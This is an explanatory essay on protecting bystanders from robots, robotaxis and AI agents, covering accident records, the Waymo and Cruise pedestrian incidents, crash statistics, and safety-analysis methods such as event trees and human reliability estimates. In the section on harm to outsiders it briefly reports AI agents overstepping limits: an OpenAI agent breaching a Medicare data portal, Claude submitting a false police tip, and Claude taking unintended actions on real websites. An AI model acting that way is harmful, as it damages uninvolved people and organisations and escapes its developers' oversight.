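The best argument against a stricter limit is that it can leave third parties worse off by prolonging a greater risk that they didn't consent to either. Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year in some city, and robotaxis would injure 40 over the same distance. A regulator that bans robotaxis until they would injure only 10 allows 60 extra injuries for each year of the ban.

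That argument works when a system replaces something more dangerous to the same people. It doesn't apply to a delivery robot on a pavement that used to have no vehicles, or to a system that moves risk from one group to another. Suppose a new fleet cuts passenger deaths from 10 to 2 a year but raises pedestrian deaths from 5 to 8. Total deaths fall from 15 to 10, but three more pedestrians die each year. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its guidance on what is reasonably practicable at hazardous sites, requires companies to weigh such added risk against a measure's benefits. Under this approach, the added pedestrian deaths count, but a larger gain for passengers can still outweigh them.

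A fairer rule would assess third parties separately. The system should not make them less safe than they were without it, and the company should reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This would be stricter than a limit on total deaths, but it wouldn't exclude a robotaxi that is safer for pedestrians than the cars it replaces.

### What robots have done to people nearby

Industrial robots have the longest record of physical harm, but the records cover workers. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counts 41 deaths in official descriptions of fatal accidents at work. Thirty-four involved stationary robots. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the victim. The descriptions mention maintenance in 24 of the 41 deaths, and 12 of those victims were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking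 for a fault.

Korean records include injuries as well as deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents, of which 46 percent happened while the robot was in operation, 43 percent during maintenance, and 11 percent during installation or preparation. The accidents during operation typically involved something unusual, such as a worker removing an object without stopping the robot properly.

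Many victims were therefore in the danger zone to do their jobs. Visitors don't clear jams, so these studies can't show how often robots will hurt them, but they do show that a barrier protects people only while they stay outside it. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including entering dangerous places. A supermarket can't respond to such behaviour by training everyone who walks in, as an employer can with its workers.

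Some of the workers injured in robot-related incidents were closer to being bystanders. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, including 22 from janitors and cleaners and 114 from the temporary staffing industry. Temporary workers often don't know the workplace and lack safety training. About 85 percent of all claims involved only medical care or at most seven days off work.

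Claims in Ohio fell by 51 percent over the 20 years. Factories were installing more robots during that time, so injuries per robot probably fell even faster, and Suresh and colleagues think new safety standards may have helped. Yearly claims fell from 68 to 23 in manufacturing and rose from 6 to 8 in services, though the change in services is too small to be sure of a trend. Service robots operate around more people who don't work with them, but existing standards focus on manufacturing.

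Mobile robots cause different injuries from stationary ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined 77 accidents that US employers had reported as severe. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke legs and feet. A robot that detects a standing adult can still run over an outstretched foot, so the study recommends collision avoidance that detects individual limbs.

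### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger and was driving empty at 17 mph (27 km/h). The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane, went round its front and ran across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

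The car was within the 25 mph speed limit at that spot, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough, given the other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. In both official accounts a vehicle hid the girl, but NHTSA's summary says she ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, which had video, describes a queue of traffic.

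Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the girl, and that an attentive human driver, according to its model, would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that's right, the car reacted very well. But the comparison starts when the girl appeared, so it leaves out how fast a careful driver would have passed a line of cars outside a school.

With an assumed reaction time of half a second and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 7.9 metres to stop from 17 mph and about 3.7 metres from 10 mph. Slowing down early protects a hidden child without relying on the car to detect her or on her to look.

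### Do robotaxis injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists?

A single crash can't show whether pedestrians are safer overall. The largest comparison comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo compares the number of injury crashes involving its cars with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance.

| Injury crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
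|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63 to 92% |

The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, a standard choice for small counts. They leave out any error in the human figures, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Its figures for human drivers come from police records in the same areas, exclude freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also adjusts these figures for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

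That adjustment is a national average and may be wrong for these cities. But without it, human drivers would still have had about 63 injury crashes with pedestrians and 44 with cyclists. Waymo's reductions would then be 89 and 80 percent, so the result doesn't depend on the adjustment.

Another objection is that average drivers are a low standard, because they include people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. If such drivers had only a third as many injury crashes with pedestrians as average drivers, they would have had 31, and Waymo's 7 would still be 77 percent fewer. The comparison also includes older cars with fewer safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study in which Waymo, over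 25.3 million miles, had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

Safety campaigners also point out that many Waymos are empty when they crash, so there is no passenger to injure. This may well make the company's overall injury rate look better, but it hardly affects the figures for pedestrians, because an empty car can still injure them.

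Waymo produced most of this evidence, although Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version in a peer-reviewed journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Over 56.7 million miles, they found statistically significant reductions in injury crashes for both pedestrians and cyclists. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) provides independent support in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers decided for themselves which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, it had only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. IIHS doesn't give separate rates for pedestrians or cyclists.

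Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, which is its most important gap for third parties. It misses harm to a cyclist who swerves to avoid a Waymo and falls under a lorry, or to someone whose ambulance arrives late because a robotaxi is blocking the road. The comparison is still fair, because the human figures also leave out vehicles that nothing touched.

The figures also can't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Drivers in the United States kill about 7,300 pedestrians a year over 3.2 trillion miles, or about 0.6 per 271 million miles. The rate is probably higher on city streets, but even a record of no pedestrian deaths would be weak evidence so far. The cars also drive only on mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so their record may not hold elsewhere.

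It also doesn't extend to other companies. IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates because they don't publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash each company has, but that can't show whether any of them crashes more often than human drivers. Companies that want to share the road with pedestrians could reasonably be required to publish their driverless mileage.

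### The Cruise crash, where the harm continued

A crash involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed how much harm a car can do after the first impact. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

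According to an engineering review that Cruise commissioned, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. It then followed its usual rule for a minor crash, which was to move out of traffic. One of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't detect that she was under the car.

Pulling over is sensible after two cars scrape each other, but dangerous when a person may be under the wheels. The car's second movement increased severity, *s* in the formula for residual risk, after the crash could no longer be prevented. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind. A stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance, but moving it is usually more dangerous until someone has established where the injured person is.

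The Waymo in Santa Monica did better. It stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistant called emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. By contrast, in the first robot death in the United States, in 1979, the robot kept working. According to Layne, nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

People outside Cruise also learned the full story late. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company didn't show it footage of the dragging when they met the day after the crash, and that it received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise said it had played the whole video at the meeting. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. A regulator that doesn't know the car moved again and dragged someone can't judge whether the rest of the fleet might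 do the same.

### Harm to people who never see the system

People may never find out that a model has scored them. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their estimated risk of fraud, and chose some of those with high scores for investigation. Journalists who obtained the model found in 2023 that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people who didn't speak fluent Dutch.

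Safety engineering has methods that can deal with such harms. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on the social and ethical risks of machine learning in industry about two of these methods. The researchers note that people often recognise such harms only afterwards, when they are harder and more expensive to correct.

The older method, *failure mode and effects analysis*, scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. A sensor fault that strands a car might get 4 × 5 × 1 = 20, with a 1 for detection because everyone notices it. A wrong fraud score might get 6 × 3 × 10 = 180. The multiplication is crude, since a severity of 6 isn't really twice as bad as a 3, but it gives weight to harm that nobody is likely to notice.

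With the other method, *system theoretic process analysis*, an analyst first identifies who could lose what, then looks for actions that could cause the loss, even if no component fails. This suits the Rotterdam case better, because the model could have calculated every score as its designers intended and still have led to unfair treatment.

AI agents can also harm people and organisations that have no connection with them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

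In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", as Fortune reports in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

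Delay makes both kinds of incident worse. For about three months, the Australian government didn't know there was a problem, so it couldn't fix the weakness, check what else had happened or warn anyone whose data was at risk. Part of such a delay can come from the developer not noticing what its agent did, and part from not telling anyone once it knew. Faster log reviews shorten the first part and a fixed deadline for telling the affected organisation shortens the second, but the outsider has no control over either.

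### Ways to protect them

The usual order of safety measures puts warnings last, and HSE also prefers measures that protect everyone to those that protect one person at a time. This suits third parties well because the preferred measures require little or nothing of the people they protect.

Separation is the most dependable safeguard. A cage keeps visitors away from a factory robot even if they know nothing about it, and a lock on the power supply protects the technician who has to go inside. For software agents, the equivalent is an isolated test environment. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Separation isn't possible for a robotaxi, which has to use public streets, or for an agent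 that books hotels, which has to reach the hotels' websites.

Where people and robots share a space, designers can limit speed and force instead. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification from 2016 for robots that work beside people, describes how to keep a robot far enough away that it can stop before contact. In simplified form,

distance = *v*ₕ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + *b*,

plus a safety margin. Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *t*ᵣ the time it takes to react, *t*ₛ the time it then takes to stop and *b* its braking distance. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4 seconds over 0.2 metres. A person who walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second needs 1.1 metres of separation. That is the speed the specification assumes if the robot can't measure the person's own. A child running at 4 metres per second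 needs 2.3 metres, so a robot set up for adults at walking pace could easily hit the child.

The specification also allows contact if the force stays low enough, and suggests a maximum of 140 newtons for sustained pressure on the chest and 65 on the face. These limits are based partly on tests of when healthy adults began to feel pain, so they may not suit children or frail people. Sharp tools are another problem because they concentrate a small force on a tiny area. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes German experiments in which robots carried tools such as knives and screwdrivers. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue.

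No car can hit people safely, but lower speeds greatly reduce the danger. One widely used American estimate puts a pedestrian's risk of death at about 10 percent for an impact at 23 mph and 50 percent at 42 mph. Driving slowly past schools also helps when the car fails to detect someone, which is likely to happen more often with some people than others. Researchers at King's College London and elsewhere tested eight pedestrian detectors and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. These were research models working from single images, whereas a robotaxi also has lidar and radar. Still, a company that reports only an average detection rate for pedestrians may be hiding its worst results for the people least able to protect themselves.

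Signals to pedestrians offer weaker protection. A display on the front of a car can show that the car has detected someone and will wait, but the person has to see the display, understand it and know that it is meant for them. A blind person can't read it, and two people at the same crossing may both think it refers to them. When Michael Clamann and colleagues tested such displays on a van in 2017, most people still relied on the van's distance and speed to decide when to cross. Slowing down early and visibly is probably a better signal, because pedestrians already understand it.

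Outsiders also need a way to report trouble. A robotaxi should show a phone number and an identifying number that people can read from the pavement, and whoever answers the phone must be able to stop the car. The phone number is little use if callers wait on hold, as San Francisco's emergency staff did during the 2025 power cut. An agent that sends email or fills in forms should identify itself and name a contact at the company responsible for it. A malfunctioning agent may omit these details, so the software that sends its messages should add them automatically.

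Reporting channels only help people who know that something has gone wrong and that an automated system was involved. A welfare recipient who doesn't know they have an unfairly high fraud score has no reason to call anyone, so the organisation using the model has to tell people that it scores them. Similarly, the developer of an agent has to keep a record of every outside system the agent touches. If the agent does something it shouldn't, the developer can work out whom to warn and contact them the same day.

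## Estimating the total risk and checking it in operation

An employee who walks beside a delivery robot can stop it before it hits someone, but also spends the whole working day near traffic. To find out whether the employee makes the service safer overall, a company has to include both effects in one estimate. It also has to show who bears the remaining risk.

Suppose the robot carries groceries along pavements and across streets at walking pace. An analyst would start by listing the ways people could get hurt, including some in which nothing breaks:

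- The robot fails to detect a person in its path and keeps going.
- It can't tell whether a crossing is safe, and it crosses into traffic.
- It stops and blocks the pavement, so a wheelchair user has to go round it in the road.
- It drives off while a customer is still reaching into it.
- A car hits an employee who is walking beside the robot or collecting it after a breakdown.

For each hazard, the analyst estimates how often it arises, which safeguards could stop it, and who gets hurt if they all fail. Workers, end users and third parties need separate risk totals, because a combined figure could hide a design that protects one group by endangering another.

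### An event tree for one hazard

An *event tree* follows a hazard through the safeguards in the order they act, branching at each one depending on whether it works. To get the frequency of an outcome, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the hazard by the probability of each branch on the path to that outcome.

This example uses invented numbers for the first hazard. The robot's main software fails to detect a person in its path 1,000 times per million kilometres. An emergency brake with its own sensors stops the robot in 90 percent of those cases. A monitor walking beside the robot stops it in 64 percent of the remaining cases. When neither stops the robot, someone needs medical treatment one time in ten.

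| Outcome | Calculation | Times per million km |
|---|---|---|
| Brake stops the robot | 1,000 × 0.9 | 900 |
| Brake fails, monitor stops the robot | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.64 | 64 |
| Both fail, nobody is hurt | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.9 | 32.4 |
| Both fail, someone is hurt | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.36 × 0.1 | 3.6 |

The brake's 90 percent has to come from tests with people the main software failed to detect, because the brake's record with pedestrians in general would probably overstate how well it works on them. The monitor's 64 percent is the hardest number to obtain because it has to come from cases where both the software and the brake failed.

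### Why catch rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose the monitor misses only 20 percent of hazards in ordinary tests. Multiplying that by the brake's 10 percent failure rate suggests that 2 percent of the software's errors get past both. The tree above has 3.6 percent because it assumes that the conditions that make the brake fail also make the monitor more likely to fail.

One reason is that both may face the same difficulty. Low light, rain, fog and smoke make camera images ambiguous, as the National Academies point out, and also make it harder for people to see. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing its driver. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side against a bright sky. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adds that the NTSB criticised a design that let the driver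 rely on the automation and disengage for long periods. The driver may therefore have missed the trailer because of the sky, because he trusted the car to watch the road, or both.

An experiment with circuit boards isolates the effect of that trust. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of the boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot made no errors in the first three rounds but missed five defects in the fourth. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups had uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, so a record of where they looked would not have revealed the problem.

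Nuclear engineers have a simple term for dependence of either kind. If *k* is the second safeguard's usual miss rate and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then

P(second misses | first missed) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*.

In a share *a* of the cases where the first safeguard fails, the cause is certain to make the second fail too. In the rest, the second has its usual chance of failing. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that this formula covers all five levels of dependence in THERP, a widely used method from 1983 for predicting human error in nuclear plants.

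| Usual miss rate (*k*) | None (*a* = 0) | Low (5%) | Moderate (14%) | High (50%) | Complete (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 24% | 31% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 14.5% | 23% | 55% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 15% | 50.5% | 100% |

Dependence weakens safeguards most when they look excellent on their own. A monitor who usually misses 1 percent of hazards misses 6 percent at the "low" level. At the "high" level, training that cuts the usual miss rate from 10 to 1 percent barely helps, because half the hazards that reach the monitor are impossible to catch.

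Nobody has good values for *a*. The THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its percentages and recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park calculated new values from student operators' runs on a nuclear simulator and got 20 to 100 percent, depending on the pair of actions. Each value is based on one or two double failures in at most 16 runs. Yang and Park also assumed that a student would otherwise fail only once in 1,000 actions, and a higher failure rate would lower their estimates.

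The circuit-board experiment implies that *a* is about 0.21. Students who worked alone missed 16 percent of the five defects, and those who followed the robot missed 34 percent, so *a* = (0.34 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16). Both groups were looking for the same defects, so this figure includes only the effect of relying on the robot. If a robot tends to miss defects that people also find difficult, the true dependence is higher. The event tree above uses 0.2, which raises the monitor's miss rate from 20 to 36 percent.

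A dependence of that size weakens the case for a second safeguard but doesn't eliminate it. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that an AI assistant can be useful in a laboratory even if it catches only 70 percent of hazards. If a researcher catches 80 percent and the two miss hazards independently, both will miss only 6 percent (0.2 × 0.3). Radpour warns that this gain shrinks if people defer to the assistant. With *a* at 0.2, the two miss 10.8 percent, still far less than the 20 percent the researcher misses alone. If *a* is above about 0.58, they miss more than the researcher would alone.

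Evidence from breast screening is mixed on whether AI and people miss the same cancers. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a pilot study with ten cancers, the AI did badly on two, most radiologists got four wrong, and one cancer was in both groups. Independent errors would produce an average overlap of 0.8 cancers, so the result fits independence, but ten cancers are too few to rule out much else. A larger comparison, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, found that masses made up about 40 percent of the cancers missed by AI and a similar share of those missed by people, which hints at shared difficulties.

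Dependence may also be weaker when the first checker is a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the error was the AI's as if it was a colleague's. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, because it raised more false alarms.

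Hiding the first checker's answers from the second makes a two-person check more effective. Two inspectors who each find 70 percent of defects would together find 91 percent if their misses were independent. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people searched images for rare targets, one after the other. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks searched for less time than first inspectors. When the marks were hidden, there was no sign that either partner made less effort. Pairs found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so adding a second checker helps even if they can see the first one's work.

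### How engineers put numbers on human action

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how often people fail at a task. In the THERP method, the analyst divides the task into steps, gives each one an error probability, adjusts for dependence on earlier steps and combines the results in a tree. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer method from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, covers detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams. Coordination matters when a monitor has to phone a dispatcher before anyone can stop a robot.

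These methods require analysts to specify exactly what a person has to do, which is useful regardless of the estimate they produce. The estimates are much less dependable. When teams of analysts predicted how often real nuclear crews would fail in simulated emergencies, their estimates for the same action typically differed by a factor of ten or more, and many were too low for the hardest actions. In some exercises, crews who had just missed a deadline completed the action soon afterwards. A first failure can therefore make later success more likely, which the dependence formula can't represent.

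The chemical industry often uses a simpler method, *layer of protection analysis*. The analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each protective layer fails, then compares the result with a target. Suppose a control fault would overfill a fuel tank once in ten years. If an operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and a separate automatic shut-off fails one time in 100, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years:

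0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year.

The one-in-ten chance that the operator fails is a customary figure, which HSE treats as typical for a well-designed system. HSE thinks one in 100 may be achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and its operator must meet the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. Some companies assume no risk reduction from people because human error is so hard to measure, according to Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011).

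Even a tenfold reduction may be too generous once equipment failures are included. In an example from *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the hardware of an ordinary alarm alone had a 4.5 percent probability of failure. If the operator also fails one time in ten, the whole layer fails about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.955 × 0.9). To keep the total at 10 percent, the operator would have to fail less than 6 percent of the time.

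The method also requires the layers of protection to be independent. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, says that HSE refuses to credit the operator as a layer if they rely on the control system's own sensor or have other demands on their time. A remote assistant who sees only the robot's camera images and answers questions from dozens of other robots would fail both tests. A monitor who walks beside one robot would do better, but has no alarm to respond to.

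Chambers also describes optimistic claims, data borrowed from unrelated sites, and desk-based studies by teams who didn't know how operators actually did the work. So a factor of ten is best treated as an upper limit until a company has measured its own people. The paid testers in Anthropic's coding study fell far short of it, approving most of the dangerous commands.

### One robot, three designs

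The delivery company could put a monitor beside each robot, let the robots consult remote approvers, or use no human safeguard at all. The comparison below counts injuries that need medical treatment, and its numbers are again invented.

- *Undetected people.* Without a human, 100 of the 1,000 errors get past the brake and cause 10 injuries. A monitor reduces these to 3.6. Remote approvers make no difference, because the robot doesn't ask about a person it hasn't detected.
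- *Uncertain crossings.* The robot is unsure about 20,000 crossings, of which 400 really are unsafe. A monitor or a remote approver wrongly sends it across in 5 percent of the unsafe cases, and one in ten of those injures a cyclist or driver. With no human, the robot always looks for another route.
- *Blocked pavements.* A robot with no one to ask stands still for longer, which causes 4 injuries. Remote approvers cut this to 1, and a monitor can move the robot aside at once.
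- *Customers.* The robot injures one customer by driving off too soon. A monitor prevents half of these injuries.
- *Workers.* At 5 km/h, a million kilometres takes 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time jobs for a year. Suppose 4 of those 100 monitors get hurt. In the other designs, only the crews who collect stranded robots are at risk, and they have to go out more often when nobody can answer the robot's questions.

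| Injuries per million km | Monitor beside the robot | Remote approvers | No human safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third parties: undetected person | 3.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Third parties: unsafe crossing | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Third parties: blocked pavement | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| **All third parties** | **5.6** | **13.0** | **14.0** |
| **End users** | **0.5** | **1.0** | **1.0** |
| **Workers** | **4.0** | **0.3** | **1.0** |
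| **Everyone** | **10.1** | **14.3** | **16.0** |

Monitors make the service safest for passers-by and customers, and remote approvers make it safest for workers. Monitors also give the lowest total risk, but that risk is concentrated on the monitors themselves. If the fleet covers a million kilometres a year, each monitor has a 1 in 25 chance of injury that year, while a resident of a city of 500,000 has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of being hurt as a third party.

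Remote approvers are better for third parties than having no human safeguard, where the robot never asks and never takes the risk, only if they wrongly approve no more than 7.5 percent of unsafe crossings. The customary error rate for an operator is 10 percent, which is already too high. Approvers help here mainly by getting the robot out of people's way, and a company might achieve the same by teaching it to wait where it obstructs people less.

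The overall ranking would change if the main software failed to detect people only about a third as often as assumed. At 100 failures per million kilometres, for example, the totals would be about 6.9 injuries with monitors, 5.3 with remote approvers and 7.0 with neither. Monitors would still be best for passers-by, but their own injuries would outweigh that advantage over remote approvers.

The total also treats all injuries as equally severe, although a car can do far more harm to a monitor than a slow robot does to a pedestrian. If workers' injuries were on average a little over twice as severe as the others, remote approvers would have the lowest total instead of monitors. The uncertainty in *a* matters less, because monitors would still have the lowest total unless *a* exceeded 0.7. The company would therefore learn more from studying its software's failures and its monitors' injuries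 than from refining the dependence term.

### What a chain of probabilities leaves out

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who helped found the field of system safety, objects to this whole way of reasoning. She argues that accidents arise from how people, machines and organisations interact, and that an analyst who looks for a chain of failures tends to find technical faults and operators' mistakes. One of her lessons is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because components can all work as designed and still cause harm together. Dobbe applies her argument to AI.

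The crash in Tempe supports her argument. An analyst could have drawn an event tree for Uber's test cars with a branch for whether the driver was watching the road. But the NTSB traced Uber's own failings to an inadequate safety culture, and a management problem like that can make failure more likely at every branch at once. The dependence term could represent this in principle, but nobody would have known what value to give it.

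Leveson's alternative is system theoretic process analysis, one of the two methods that Rismani and colleagues discussed with people who work on machine learning risks. After listing the possible losses, the analyst maps who controls what and what feedback they get, then asks whether each control action would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. One control action for the delivery robot is a remote approval to cross. Suppose an approver correctly says the road is clear, but a poor connection delays the answer by eight seconds, and a cyclist arrives before the robot receives it. Nobody has made a mistake, and the list of hazards at the start would probably have led an analyst to check only whether the answer was right. The remedy is a rule that approvals expire after a second or two.

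This method is better at finding hazards, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are, so the company can't use it to determine whether monitors prevent more injuries than they suffer. It therefore makes sense to use this method first to find hazards and rule out as many as possible by design, and then to estimate the risk of those that remain.

Leveson's objection also means that the estimate applies only under particular conditions. A 20 percent miss rate for monitors, for example, applies only to a particular organisation, with a set shift length, one robot per person and a manager who acts on test results. The estimate should list those conditions beside the number and name the person responsible for maintaining them.

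### What to measure after launch

Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that no data set covers everything that can happen in the real world, so a system tends to perform worse there than in tests before launch. The company should therefore choose measurements during operation that check the numbers in its estimate.

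| Measurement | What it checks | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors' misses in planted tests | The monitors' miss rate | People may watch more closely when they expect tests |
| Approvers' errors on unsafe crossings | The 5 percent error rate | Random samples contain few unsafe crossings |
| Slowest response times | How long robots block pavements | An average hides the worst evenings |
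| Overrides by monitors | How often the software fails | They also fall if monitors stop looking |
| Emergency braking | Near misses | It leaves out people the brake failed to detect |
| Complaints from outsiders | Harm without contact | Few people may know where to complain |

If monitors stop the robots half as often as they did last month, the software may have improved or the monitors may have become complacent. Override counts therefore need to be read alongside the monitors' catch rate in planted tests. A steady catch rate suggests that the software improved, and a falling one suggests complacency.

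Approvers' errors are hard to measure. In the example, 98 percent of the crossings they judge are safe, so a manager who rechecks 400 random answers will find only about eight that concern unsafe crossings. It would be better to replay recordings of crossings known to be unsafe. Even then, 20 errors in 400 replays would fit a true error rate of about 3 to 8 percent, so the manager still couldn't tell whether approvers are better than no human safeguard. With 80 errors in 1,600 replays, the range narrows to about 4 to 6 percent, which is below the 7.5 percent at which the ranking changes.

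HSE recommends that chemical sites also track operators' workload, the number of nuisance alarms, and what operators think of the system. Staff often know about problems before they appear in the figures. Dobbe notes that people may not use a reporting system if it is confusing, if nobody follows up, or if they fear that someone will use the report against them. The first two reasons apply equally to a blind pedestrian who trips over a parked robot and can't find a phone number on it.

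### When zero accidents means something

A fleet with no injuries so far may be safe, or may not have driven far enough to have had one. The *rule of three* puts an upper limit on the injury rate. If there have been no injuries in *n* kilometres, the true rate is below about 3/*n* per kilometre with 95 percent confidence, because a rate of 3/*n* would produce no injuries over that distance only about 5 percent of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05).

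To show that the robots with monitors injure fewer than 5.6 third parties per million kilometres, the company would need about 536,000 kilometres without an injury. But if 5.6 is the true rate, the fleet will injure three people on average over that distance and has only a 5 percent chance of injuring none, so it will almost always fail the test even though the estimate is right. It would be fairer to compare the number of injuries with the prediction. For example, if the estimate were right, twelve or more injuries in the first million kilometres would happen by chance only about one time in 80.

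Checking a death rate requires far more exposure. A robotaxi fleet would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show that its pedestrian death rate was lower than the average for human drivers in the United States. That is nearly five times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had travelled by June 2026.

The rule also works for tests of people. If a monitor catches all of 30 planted failures, the monitor's miss rate for failures of that kind is probably below 10 percent. If the monitor catches all of 300, the rate is probably below 1 percent. After a single miss, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so it takes 47 tests instead of 30 to show that the rate is probably below 10 percent.

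Only kilometres driven in comparable conditions count towards these totals. Kilometres in a quiet suburb on summer afternoons are little evidence of the risk on dark winter evenings outside a school. A software update can also make earlier kilometres less relevant, and a fleet that drives 50,000 kilometres a month and updates its software every month would never reach 536,000 on one version. The company can learn sooner from near misses. At the assumed rate, the emergency brake should stop the robots about 45 times a month, so 70 stops in the month after an update would be a clear warning. A drop to 20 would be harder to interpret, because the brake might have become worse at detecting people.

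### When to make a new estimate

The company needs a new estimate whenever a change could affect one of the numbers in the tree. Staffing changes are easy to overlook because the robot stays the same. Suppose a manager assigns each remote approver twice as many robots. The robots then wait longer for approval, and injuries from blocked pavements rise from 1 to 2 per million kilometres. Third parties are now no safer than they would be without a human safeguard, even if the approvers' answers are as good as before.

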